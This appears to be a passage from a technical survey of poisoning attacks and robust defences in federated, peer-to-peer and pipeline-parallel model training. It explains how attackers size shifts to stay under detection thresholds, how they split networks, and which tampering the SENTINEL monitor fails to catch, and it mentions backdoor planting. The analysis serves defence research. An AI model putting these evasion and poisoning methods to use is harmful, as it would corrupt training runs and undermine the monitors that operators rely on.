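Xie and colleagues argue that the definition of Byzantine tolerance should require a non-negative inner product rather than a bounded distance. This is not quite fair as a criticism of Krum, because Blanchard and colleagues' first condition already requires a positive inner product. The two papers' results are compatible because the guarantee for Krum assumes very little noise, and Xie and colleagues point out that this assumption must fail as the gradient approaches zero. The attackers in their paper also made up 48 and 44 per cent of the participants, the most that each rule is meant to tolerate.

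### Small shifts that add up

The early defences relied on the assumption that an attacker must make large changes to do harm. Baruch and colleagues disproved this in 2019 with an attack that uses small, consistent shifts. Their attackers don't need to see honest updates because, when everyone's data are alike, a group of attackers can estimate the average and standard deviation of those updates from its own data.

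The paper calculates how far false values can be from the honest average and still determine the median. Suppose 24 of 50 participants are attackers. They need two more participants for a majority of 26, so they choose a value that at least two honest participants will exceed by chance. Two out of 50 is 4 per cent, and on a bell curve 4 per cent of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The attackers therefore all send the honest average plus 1.75 standard deviations.

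This calculation seems to overestimate the range. Only the 26 honest participants vary by chance, and 4 per cent of 26 is about one participant, not two. An average of two requires a shift of about 1.43σ. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Baruch and colleagues found that even a shift of 1σ sometimes gave attackers control. They report that corrupting 20 per cent of participants was enough to reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50 per cent.

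The toy model with the loss (x − 3)² shows how such shifts accumulate. Suppose x starts at its best value, 3, honest gradients have a standard deviation of 2, and attackers shift the aggregate by one standard deviation every round. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first round moves x to only 3.2, where the loss is 0.04. After ten rounds x is 3.89 and the loss is 0.80. x eventually settles at 4, because the honest gradients grow as x moves away from 3 until they balance the shift. If the loss were flat in that direction, x would keep drifting.

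A robust rule can do worse than the plain average against this attack. Krum, for example, may select a false update, which is then not diluted by honest ones. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) tested the attack with 9 attackers among 25 participants and a shift of 1σ. The middle column below is a rough calculation of how far each rule's result should move, assuming that honest values follow a bell curve and the trimmed mean drops nine values at each end. The last column is the paper's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10.

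| Rule | Calculated shift of the aggregate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.36σ | 52.3 per cent |
| Trimmed mean | 0.67σ | 40.5 per cent |
| Median | 0.72σ | 34.8 per cent |
| Krum | 1σ | 23.7 per cent |

The ranking was the same on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, Krum reached 89.1 per cent and averaging only 55.3, so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation.

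### Rules with memory

According to Baruch and colleagues, all defences in 2019 treated each round separately. A shift of one standard deviation looks normal in any single round and becomes suspicious only when it recurs. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi replied in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) that aggregation rules need memory of past rounds.

With momentum, a simple form of memory, each participant sends 0.9 times its previous message plus 0.1 times its new gradient. Honest participants' errors point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel, so their standard deviation falls from σ to about 0.23σ. Attackers who keep shifting by σ in the same direction are now more than four of these smaller standard deviations from the mean, where a robust rule can reject them. To stay within one, they have to reduce the shift to about 0.23σ. In the toy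 model, x then settles at 3.23 instead of 4, and the extra loss is about 0.05 instead of 1.

Averaging each participant's updates over time exposes attackers only if honest participants differ from one another by chance. A hospital with unusual patients will send updates that differ from the others in the same way every round, so averaging makes it stand out just as an attacker would. Such consistent differences between honest participants also limit what any aggregation rule can achieve. Keeping a record of past updates is also of little use when phones take part only once, or when an attacker can discard a bad record by registering again.

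Other defences keep a history of each participant. FLDetector, as Shome and Eiers describe it, looks for participants whose updates are inconsistent with their past behaviour. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another too closely across rounds, on the theory that colluders tend to send similar updates. In tests by Mouri and colleagues, FoolsGold did badly with few attackers, better with more, and badly again with many. Attackers can also plan over several rounds. The attack in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* keeps the false updates pointing in the same direction throughout training so that they don't cancel out.

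### Attacks as optimisation problems

A fixed shift of one standard deviation may be more cautious than it has to be, or not cautious enough. Later attacks treat the size of the shift as something to optimise. The attacker starts from an honest update, chooses a harmful direction ψ and sends

false update = honest update + μ · ψ

with μ as large as possible while the server still accepts the result. The attacks differ mainly in what they assume about the server's test.

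Fang, Cao and colleagues, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Against Krum, as Mouri and colleagues summarise the method, the attacker looks for a shift at which Krum still selects the false update, and the other attackers send updates close to it. These nearby updates lower the false update's score, as the identical copies do in the example from Xie and colleagues. Against the trimmed mean, the false values are so extreme that the server drops many of them, but it also drops honest values at the opposite end.

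Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) includes two attacks that don't require knowledge of the rule. They replace the server's actual test with a general limit on distance, so they do assume that the attacker can see or estimate honest updates:

- In Min-Max, the false update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
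- In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates is no larger than the largest such sum for an honest update.

These limits leave an attacker little room when the model has one parameter. If the honest updates are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, neither attack can go below 0.8. With millions of parameters, the attacker has much more room, because the errors in the honest updates point in nearly perpendicular directions. If each honest update is a distance s from the true gradient, two of them are about 1.41s apart. A false update shifted from the true gradient by s, directly against it, is also about 1.41s from each honest one, so it passes the Min-Max test.

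All the attackers can use the same shift, of length s, so their shifts add up in the average while the honest errors largely cancel. If attackers make up a share p of the participants, the average is roughly the true gradient g minus a shift of length p · s, and it points the wrong way once ‖g‖ < p · s. With 20 per cent attackers, this happens when the honest error is more than five times as large as the gradient. If Krum selects a false update, the error only has to be larger than the gradient. The false updates do not look like outliers in either case.

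### Attackers who do not coordinate

Most of these attacks require the attackers to share information. Mouri and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a large system of phones, because the attacker would have to maintain contact with all the compromised devices without a firewall detecting it. In their attack, XFED, each compromised device works alone, with access to its own data and training program and the global models the server sends out, but not to the aggregation rule or other devices' updates.

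Each attacker computes an honest update and then moves it backwards. The stronger version of XFED moves it in exactly the opposite direction to the honest update, so parameters with large honest changes get large false ones. The attacker bases the size of the move on how much the global model has been changing between rounds, which should indicate the scale of the updates that the server has been accepting. The estimate uses medians, so a few unusual rounds don't distort it.

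This works without coordination, probably because the attackers all start from honestly computed updates. Each honest update is the true gradient plus an error of its own. When many attackers reverse their updates, the errors partly cancel, but the reversed gradient is common to all of them.

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets against the plain average and nine defences, usually with attackers making up 20 per cent of participants. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost under XFED, averaged over the last tenth of training, next to the largest loss from any of the six older attacks they compared. Multi-Krum averages several updates with low Krum scores. FLAME removes updates that are unusually far from the current global model. FLTrust compares each update with a gradient the server computes from its own small, clean dataset.

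| Rule | MNIST: XFED | MNIST: worst older attack | CIFAR-10: XFED | CIFAR-10: worst older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

Without an attack, accuracy was between 93 and 96 per cent on MNIST and between 80 and 87 per cent on CIFAR-10. A drop of 76.5 points on CIFAR-10 left the model no more accurate than random guessing.

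FLAME, a newer defence, did much worse than the median. Mouri and colleagues explain that defences like FLAME try to remove outliers before aggregating, and XFED is designed to produce updates that don't look like outliers. Once a false update gets past the filter, it counts in full. The median and the trimmed mean restrict each parameter separately, so they limit the damage even when the false updates haven't been identified.

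The paper's claim that XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases is too broad. In the table, an older attack did at least as well against every rule except FLAME and, on MNIST, Multi-Krum. The Fashion-MNIST comparison is also doubtful. Under five aggregation rules, the reported losses from Min-Max and the small-shift attack are identical to two decimal places for two different neural networks, which is probably a copying error. The paper shows more convincingly that attackers who know so little can do about as much damage as those who know much more.

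A fifth of the participants is a large share, though. Mouri and colleagues calculate that this would mean 200,000 compromised devices in a system with a million. On MNIST, XFED could still defeat FLAME and several other filters when 5 per cent of participants were attackers.

FLTrust was the most consistent defence because its reference point doesn't depend on the participants. However, the server needs clean data that resemble the training data. When the share of the server's Purchase examples that came from one class rose from 10 to 70 per cent, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent, and the accuracy lost to XFED rose from 8.8 to 14.8 points. Mouri and colleagues object that a server in federated learning isn't supposed to hold participants' data. That objection doesn't apply to a run like Covenant-72B, where the organisers prepared the training text themselves.

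### A defence that examines how updates compress

Since distances between updates reveal so little, Shome and Eiers look for another sign of tampering. Their defence, CRAFT, uses lossy compression, which makes data smaller by discarding some detail. The server compresses and restores each update, then measures how it has changed. The measurements include the size of the error, the number of entries near zero and the compressed size. Honest updates should change in similar ways because they come from the same kind of training. Participants can't falsify the measurements directly because the server takes them.

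CRAFT then finds the most compact group that contains a majority of the participants. A participant whose measurements are a distance d from the group's centre, in units of the group's radius, gets the weight

1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0.06 at the edge. Finally, the server takes a weighted median of each parameter. It doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, but more than half of the participants have to be honest.

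The tests used 25 participants, 9 of them attackers, and three datasets on which the participants held similar data. The table below gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. DnC, an earlier defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their attacks, searches the updates for suspicious directions and removes the participants that contribute most to them.

| Attack | Average | Median | Krum | DnC | CRAFT |
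|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, ε of 10 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| Min-Max | 19.4 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| Min-Sum | 23.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 59.9 | 58.4 |
| Multi-round consistency | 10.0 | 13.9 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 56.7 |

The first row agrees with Xie and colleagues' 2019 finding that large reversed gradients defeat the median but not Krum. Across the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, CRAFT was best in 7 and never more than 1.7 points behind the best, while DnC was best in 8 and never more than 3.7 points behind. CRAFT's main advantage over DnC is therefore practical, since DnC must be given the expected number of attackers. Bulyan also did badly in several tests, but 9 attackers among 25 is more than it is designed for.

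CRAFT gives at least three honest participants a weight below 0.06 in every round, because the central group contains 13 of the 25 participants and at most 9 of the 12 outside it can be attackers. This does little harm when everyone's data are alike, but a participant with unusual data may have almost no influence on the model throughout training. Shome and Eiers say that CRAFT is not meant for strongly heterogeneous data, although in a limited test with uneven data the attackers' combined weight stayed below 2 per cent.

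The tests did not include XFED. Shome and Eiers did test an attacker who knew how CRAFT worked but could adjust only the size of its reversed gradient, not the direction. This hardly changed the results on CIFAR-10 and Purchase, but on Fashion-MNIST accuracy fell further and the attackers occasionally gained noticeable weight. An attacker who could also choose the direction might find harmful updates that compress like honest ones.

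## Degradation in peer-to-peer networks and in models split between participants

Without a server, an attacker has no single aggregate to corrupt. In peer-to-peer training, each participant averages only the models its neighbours send, so the damage can differ from one participant to the next. In pipeline parallelism, participants compute directly on one another's messages, so one false message can corrupt the computation at every later stage.

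### Three aims on a small network

After its gradient step in each round, participant i in a peer-to-peer network replaces its model with a weighted average:

new xᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is the model that participant j sent, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives it, which is zero if the two have no link. The weights add up to 1. An attacker can send different models to different neighbours.

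Suppose four honest participants form a line, A–B–C–D. An attacker, M, is linked to B, C and a fifth honest participant, E, who has no other link. Every link has a weight of ¼, and participants give the remaining weight to their own models. Each model has one parameter. The loss is (x − 2)² on A's and B's data, (x − 4)² on C's and D's, and (x − 3)² on E's, so the best shared value is 3. If the learning rate were 0.1 and M always sent 3, the models of A to D would settle between 2.4 and 3.6.

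| Aim | What M sends each round | Where the honest models settle |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the neighbours | 13 to B and C | B at 7.8, C at 8.2, A at 4.9, D at 6.1 |
| Isolate one victim | 13 to E, 3 to B and C | E at 9.25, A to D between 2.4 and 3.6 |
| Stop the models from agreeing | 0 to B, 6 to C | A and B at 2, C and D at 4 |

When M sends false values to its neighbours, the models at A and D degrade less than those at B and C, because the false values reach A and D only through B and C, where training on local data counteracts them. E has no such protection because it is connected only to M. M could also send E's own model back to it every round, so that E would train alone and get no benefit from the network, without seeing anything unusual.

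The third attack cancels the pull between the two halves of the line. B averages its own 2, A's 2, C's 4 and M's 0, and gets 2 again. C averages 4, 4, 2 and 6, and gets 4 again. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) calls this a dissensus attack. The attacker works out how strongly a victim's honest neighbours pull it towards them, then sends a model that pulls at least as hard in the opposite direction. If M sent −2 to B and 8 to C instead, B and C would start to move apart.

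Each half ends up with a model that is perfect for its own data and has a loss of 4 on the other half's. The average of the four models is still exactly 3, so collecting and averaging them would undo the damage in this example. With neural networks, averaging can fail. He and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in a network of two fully connected groups joined by a single link. With two older robust aggregation rules, the models averaged within each group scored over 80 per cent, while the average of all the models scored under 30 per cent. The groups had settled on different solutions, even though their data were alike and there was no attacker.

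### Why robust rules can split a network

Using the median as a defence can cause disagreement by itself. If M leaves the network, B receives 2 from A and 4 from C, and its own model is 2, so the median is 2. C gets 4 in the same way. Each treats the only message from the other half as an outlier, so the halves never learn from each other.

He and colleagues observed this in an experiment with handwritten digits. One group of participants held only images of 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. With no attackers, participants using any of three older robust rules reached only about 50 per cent accuracy, roughly what a model would score if it recognised only five of the ten digits. Plain averaging did much better. Adding a second link between the groups didn't help the older rules, because the other group's models still looked like outliers.

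The paper's own rule, ClippedGossip, limits how far each neighbour can move a participant's model, without discarding any neighbour's model. Participant i computes the difference xⱼ − xᵢ for each neighbour j, shortens it to length r if it is longer, and averages the results. If M sends 13 and r is 1, M can move B by at most ¼ per round. On the two-group network, ClippedGossip matched plain averaging. In tests with two attackers and nine or ten honest participants on better connected networks, it was consistently the best of the rules compared.

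But clipping does not stop the third attack on the line of four. M's false 0 and C's honest 4 are equally far from B's 2, so clipping shortens both differences by the same amount for any r, and they still cancel. When He and colleagues used the dissensus attack against ClippedGossip on the two-group network, model quality dropped significantly as the attackers gained weight. With enough weight, the average of all the models was worse than the averages within the groups, so the groups had again separated.

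### Position matters more than numbers

M is one of six participants, but it supplies a quarter of what B and C average. He et al. argue that the harm in such a network depends on the weight of dishonest participants' links to honest ones, not on the share of participants who are dishonest. One attacker with heavy links to everyone can do great harm, while many attackers with very light links may do almost none.

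Their guarantee for ClippedGossip depends on three quantities:

- w is the largest total weight that any honest participant gives to attackers.
- κ measures how well connected the honest participants are without the attackers. One round of honest averaging removes at least a share κ of their disagreement.
- ζ measures heterogeneity, the typical difference between one honest participant's gradient and the honest average.

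If w is small enough compared with κ², training reaches a region where the average squared gradient is roughly

w · ζ² / κ²

or less, up to a constant. For the line of four, w is 0.25 and κ is about 0.15, so w/κ² is about 12, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Because κ enters as a square, a few extra links can help a great deal. In the digit experiment, one additional random link raised κ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which makes w/κ² about 3.4 times smaller for the same w. He and colleagues recommend adding random links for this reason. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) proposes further clipping rules, for which it claims tight convergence results.

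A well-placed attacker can also make agreement impossible, whatever rule participants use to combine the values they receive. In a proof by He and colleagues, every participant holds a 0 or a 1, and the honest ones want to find the average of their values. Suppose two fully linked groups of 100 are joined by one link, and an attacker has one link to each group. Everyone in the first group holds 0. In one case, the second group also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to connect the first group to a third group whose members all hold 1. In the other case, the second group holds 1 and the attacker's invented group holds 0. The first group cannot tell these cases apart, so it cannot know whether the average is 0 or 0.5.

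The first group receives the same messages in both scenarios, from one group of zeros and one group of ones, but the true average is 0 in one scenario and 0.5 in the other, so its answer will be wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. The attacker controls 2 of 9,903 links.

Fewer studies have measured how damage spreads with distance from the attacker. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) put one attacker in a network of 16 participants who held different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images. The attacker planted a backdoor, and over time its success rate exceeded 60 per cent on average across the honest models and 80 per cent among the attacker's direct neighbours. Participants farther away must therefore have been less affected, though the backdoor probably still worked on many of their models.

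These figures may not carry over to general degradation. Honest training corrects errors on ordinary inputs more readily than it removes a backdoor, so general damage might fade faster with distance. But an attacker who doesn't have to preserve accuracy can send far more extreme models.

Neighbours can also help one another detect attacks. Biswas and colleagues propose a defence in which a participant who suspects a backdoor in a neighbour's model asks that neighbour's other neighbours whether they have found a similar trigger. General degradation has no trigger to compare, but B and C could compare the models that M sent them and find that one was 0 and the other 6. M might then accuse B of lying. Digital signatures would settle the dispute, but He and colleagues object that signature systems require much more communication and an identity for each participant that everyone else knows. Comparing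 models would not catch the first attack, because M sends 13 to both B and C.

Some systems exchange only part of the model at a time. Agora, for example, exchanged a rotating 5 per cent every 20 steps. An attacker who can falsify only the part being exchanged needs 20 exchanges, or 400 steps, to reach every parameter, which gives honest training more time to counteract the changes.

It is less clear that a check on distance would gain anything. If complete honest models typically differ by a distance s, pieces containing 5 per cent of the model differ by about 0.22s. An attacker who shifts each piece by that much shifts the whole model by s after 20 exchanges, which is as far as it could have shifted the model in one complete exchange.

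### How a false activation passes through a pipeline

Suppose a model has four stages, and each stage multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is 1, the correct answer is 3, and the loss is the squared error. The model already outputs 3, so every gradient should be 0. The participant at stage 2 then sends −2 instead of 2.

| Stage | Weight | Correct output | Output under attack | Gradient for the weight under attack |
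|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −36 |
| 2 (attacker) | 2 | 2 | −2 | chosen by the attacker |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 36 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | −3 | 24 |

The final answer is −3, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is 2 · (−3 − 3) = −12. Stage 4 multiplies this by its input, −2, to get the gradient for its own weight, 24, and by its weight to get −18, which it sends back to stage 3. Stage 3 does the same. Even if the attacker handles the backward pass honestly, stage 1 receives −36. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights of the three honest stages become 1.36, 0.64 and 1.26. If the attacker now behaves honestly, the pipeline's answer is 2.19 instead of 3.

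An attacker that sends the correct activation forward but a false gradient backward corrupts the training of only the stages before it. Dolatabadi and colleagues give this as one reason why false activations can do more harm than false gradients. The other reason is that activations are orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, which leaves more room for tampering.

A false activation can also make honest participants look guilty. The participant at stage 3 correctly multiplied −2 by 1, but anyone who knows that stage 3 usually sends about 2 would suspect it. The attacker might even escape notice. Suppose each stage amplifies errors by a factor of 1.5 and a monitor flags any deviation above 0.3. The monitor would miss a deviation of 0.1 at the attacker's stage, but three honest stages later the deviation would have grown to 0.34, and the monitor would flag an honest participant.

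### How SENTINEL assigns blame

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to find the guilty participant without repeating anyone's computation. All messages between stages pass through verifiers, which keep a running average of what each stage normally sends:

new average = 0.9 · old average + 0.1 · average of this step's activations

Gradients have their own running average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The verifier measures each message's distance from the running average in four ways, including the mean absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

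The verifier then compares each of the four distances with recent ones from the same stage. It flags the participant if any distance is too far from the median, judged by the spread of the middle half of recent distances. The limit adjusts automatically to keep false alarms rare. Five flags lead to a ban, and a deviation 100 times over the limit leads to an immediate ban. A run of 100 clean steps cancels one flag.

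A verifier that flags a batch notifies the later verifiers that the batch is tainted. They ignore further anomalies in it, to avoid blaming honest participants, and leave it out of their running averages. On the backward pass, the verifiers replace the tainted gradients with their running average, so training continues.

This protects honest participants only if the verifiers flag the attacker first. The risk is greater in SWARM, a pipeline system that sends each batch to whichever participants are free. An undetected attacker in SWARM can gradually distort every verifier's running average until the verifiers treat all the honest participants at a stage as abnormal.

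The memory in the running average is essential. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages only with the current step's average, SENTINEL flagged every attacker, but only 23 per cent of the participants it flagged were attackers, and the validation loss ended at 6.25. These figures are consistent with 24 attackers among 104 flagged participants, which would be everyone in the 13 stages where attackers were allowed.

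### What the attacks did to a language model

The main experiments used a Llama-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 16 layers, one per stage. Eight participants held each stage, for 128 in total. In the stages open to attack, 25 per cent of participants were malicious, and they began attacking in groups rather than all at once. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained each model for 5,000 steps, the first 1,000 without attacks. The table gives validation loss on C4, a collection of web text, for some of the attacks.

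| False signal | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | none present |
| Activations set to zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100 per cent |
| Random activations | 7.78 | 3.83 | 100 per cent |
| Activations with reversed signs | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100 per cent |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100 per cent |
| Gradients set to zero | 3.94 | 3.83 | 100 per cent |
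| Gradients with reversed signs | 3.89 | 3.89 | none |
| Gradients with 1 per cent of signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | none |

The figure of 11.76 is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. If a model gives each of V tokens the same probability, 1/V, its loss is ln V on any text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which is consistent with the parameter counts that Dolatabadi and colleagues list, and ln 128,256 is 11.76. The loss was also 11.761 on the two other datasets they tested, as expected if the text made no difference.

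This result probably reflects the attackers' presence more than lasting damage to the parameters. Llama's layers have no constant terms, so if one stage outputs only zeros, every later stage does too. The model then gives every token the same score, however good its parameters are. Such an exact match suggests the attackers were still sending zeros when the loss was measured. If so, much of the harm would disappear once they left, and 11.76 overstates the damage to the global model itself.

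Several other activation attacks, including random values, ended between about 7.7 and 7.8. A plausible explanation is that the later stages received nothing useful about the text and could learn only how common each token is.

Reversed gradients did little harm, perhaps because honest participants outnumbered the attackers. If two of eight gradients at a stage have the wrong sign, the average shrinks to (6 − 2)/8, or half its proper size, but still points in the right direction. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, also largely compensates for gradients that are uniformly too small. Old gradients did far more damage than reversed ones, so the claim that activation attacks are more dangerous holds only for some types of tampering.

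### The attacks SENTINEL missed

On C4 and on FineWeb, another collection of web text, SENTINEL caught no attackers who reversed some or all of the signs of gradients. On a third dataset, OpenWebText, it caught 17 per cent of the attackers who reversed 1 per cent of the signs, 4 per cent of those who reversed 10 per cent, and none who reversed more. It may have missed so many because it measures how far each gradient is from a running average. Gradients from different batches of text partly cancel, so this average can be close to zero. If the average is 0 and an honest gradient is 0.5, the reversed gradient, −0.5, is equally far from the average.

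Dolatabadi and colleagues say that undetected attacks have a negligible effect, which is fair when compared with a loss of 7 or 11. On C4, reversing all the signs raised the loss by 0.07, or about 7 per cent in perplexity. Reversing 1 per cent of them raised the loss by 0.17, or about 18 per cent in perplexity. That is well beyond chance, since repeated runs of two other attacks varied by less than 0.01.

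It is also a substantial loss to someone paying for training. In the same paper, a model twice the size, with 1.2 billion parameters, reached 3.72 without an attack, only 0.10 better than the smaller model. An undetected attacker could therefore worsen the result by more than doubling the model's size improved it.

Detection was less reliable in some larger tests. With 256 participants, SENTINEL caught 26 per cent of attackers who added random noise to activations. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model it caught none, although the loss rose only slightly. In the same model, it caught every attacker who sent old activations, but 62.5 per cent of the participants it accused were honest. That proportion is consistent with SENTINEL again accusing everyone in the stages open to attack, in this case 15 attackers and 25 honest participants. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that false accusations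 in this test need to be reduced.

SENTINEL caught attackers who knew how it worked, kept their own running average and sent values that drifted from it in a fixed direction. Dolatabadi and colleagues also varied how many attackers acted at the same time, and detection remained effective until about 60 per cent of them acted at once. However, the drifting attack followed a particular method, and an attacker free to design its own might start from the sign reversals that SENTINEL rarely catches.

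Most of the runs were also short. The main ones used about 490 million tokens, fewer than one per parameter. In runs six times as long, the final loss for the Llama model stayed within 0.01 of an attack-free run on all three datasets, but only one attacker was active at a time.

### What the convergence theorem proves

The theorem links the alarm threshold to the damage undetected attackers can do. Let p be the share of attackers in a stage, and suppose each changes its activations by at most ε. The argument has four steps.

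1. The attackers move the running average by at most p · ε.
2. If L is the most that the distance measure can change per unit of tampering, the measured distance changes by at most L · (1 + p) · ε. The verifier raises an alarm above a threshold τ, so attackers can stay hidden with changes up to ε = τ / (L · (1 + p)).
3. Later stages may amplify the changes, by at most a factor G in total. The averaged gradient for the stage's parameters is then wrong by at most Z = p · G · τ / (L · (1 + p)).
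4. Over T steps of gradient descent with momentum, the average squared gradient is at most a/T + b · Z² + c · σ², where σ² is the noise from sampling and a, b and c don't depend on T.

As T grows, the first term disappears and training reaches a region whose size depends on the threshold and the noise. A lower threshold makes the region smaller but causes more false alarms.

The second step has a gap. The proof shows that small changes escape detection, but the conclusion requires that changes which escape detection are small. Reversing a gradient is a counterexample. Turning 0.5 into −0.5 changes it by 1, twice the gradient's size, but leaves it at the same distance from an average of 0. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that undetected attacks do limited harm.

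Even without this gap, the limit could be loose because G is the product of the largest amplification at each later stage. If each of 12 later stages can amplify errors by 1.5, G is at least 130. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold and gradient descent with momentum, while the experiments used adaptive thresholds and AdamW. As with Krum, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good model.

### What an operator has to trust

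SENTINEL requires trusted machines, called verifiers, between all the stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that this is cheap, because systems like SWARM already have machines that relay messages and need no GPU. They estimate that a relay costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains a stage. The verifiers only compare statistics, so they can't confirm that anyone computed a contribution honestly. The network coordinator still has to run them, and the paper leaves open how volunteers could take over this role.

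Honest participants must also run the first stage and the last two. Otherwise an attacker could change the text as it enters the pipeline, or the labels and the loss at the end, where no later check would help. In the main experiment, 24 of the 128 participants ran these stages. Agora came close to this arrangement, since Pluralis ran the first and last of its seven stages.

An honest majority at every stage is harder to ensure. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment provides one, with probability at least 1 − e, if the total number of attackers is no more than

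kd/2 − k · √((d/2) · ln(k/e))

where k is the number of stages and d the number of participants at each. With 16 stages, 100 participants per stage and e = 0.05, this allows 528 attackers among 1,600. With eight participants per stage, as in the experiments, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

At that size, if each participant had a 25 per cent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of the 13 attackable stages lacked an honest majority would be about 79 per cent. The experiments avoided this by fixing the number of attackers at each stage. A real attacker might also be able to influence which stage it joins if, as in Agora, assignment isn't random.

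Finally, SENTINEL needs a warm-up period in which every participant is honest, so that it can learn what normal messages look like. In the main experiments this took a fifth of the run, and detectors that started earlier wrongly flagged many honest participants. Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that operators commonly stabilise training on their own machines before admitting the public. That is reasonable for a company opening its own run, but strangers starting a run together would have no operator to do this.

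None of this protects the averaging of weights among participants who hold the same stage. Ersoy and colleagues planted their pipeline backdoor by altering a stage's weights, and a saboteur could do the same while handling every message correctly. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest adding a robust aggregation rule to protect the averaging. They trained models with SENTINEL and either Krum or Bulyan, and the final loss was close to that of an attack-free run. But the attackers in those tests falsified only activations and gradients, so the results show that the defences are compatible but leave open whether the rules would stop false weights. With eight participants per stage, Krum's guarantee covers at most two attackers and Bulyan's covers one, while the tests had three.

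## How much damage no defence can prevent

Better aggregation rules and detectors can reduce the damage from false updates, but no design can prevent all of it, because a server that has only the participants' updates will sometimes receive the same updates in two situations that require different answers.

### When half of the participants may be false

Suppose four participants train a model with one parameter, and up to two of them may be dishonest. Two send gradients of the loss x², which is lowest at 0, and two send gradients of (x − 1)², which is lowest at 1. If one pair is dishonest, the right answer is where the other pair's loss is lowest. The server receives the same messages whichever pair is dishonest, so it gives the same answer, which is off by at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. Picking an answer at random doesn't help, because its expected distances from 0 and 1 add up to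 at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2.

The false pair can also place its minimum as far away as it likes. If the two minima are at 0 and 1,000, the error is at least 500. So once half of the participants may be false, no rule can guarantee any limit on the error. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021).

Giving all the honest participants the same data would not help, because they already agree perfectly in both situations. Training for longer would not help either, because the false pair can keep answering as honest participants with a different minimum would. The server needs another source of information, such as its own clean data, which FLTrust uses, or a recomputation of the participants' work.

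### Five participants, two of whom may be false

If most participants are honest, a defence can limit the error, but some error remains if the honest participants' data differ. Suppose five participants have squared losses (x − a)², where a is 0 for three of them and 1 for the other two, and up to two of the five may be dishonest. The server's goal is to minimise the average loss over the honest participants, which it would do by setting x to the average of their values of a.

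If both participants at 1 are false, the honest optimum is 0. If two of the three at 0 are false, the honest minima are 0, 1 and 1, and the optimum is 2/3. The messages are again the same in both cases, so any answer is at least 1/3 away from one of the two optima. With these losses, the excess loss (the loss above the lowest possible) is the squared distance from the optimum, so it is at least 1/9 in one of the two cases.

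| Server's answer | Excess loss if both participants at 1 are false | Excess loss if two participants at 0 are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 (the plain average) | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2/3 | 0.44 | 0 |

The plain average does well here only because the false participants send moderate values. A cautious rule can also increase the loss when nobody is attacking. If all five participants are honest, the optimum is 0.4, and a server that uses the median has an excess loss of 0.16.

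*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack called mimic, which exploits the server's inability to tell attackers from honest participants with unusual data. All the attackers copy one honest participant. Exact copies would be easy to spot, but a little noise would presumably disguise them. In a test on MNIST, five of the 25 participants were attackers, and participants held different digits. Accuracy was 37 per cent with Krum and 64 per cent with the median, but 93 per cent with plain averaging. When participants held similar data, every rule stayed above 90 per cent.

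### The general bound

Let δ be the share of participants who may be false, and let ζ again measure heterogeneity, with ζ² as an upper limit on the average squared distance between honest gradients and their average. Let μ be the least curvature of the honest losses. For the loss (x − a)², the curvature is 2. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training algorithm there are losses on which its expected excess loss is at least

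a constant · δ · ζ² / μ

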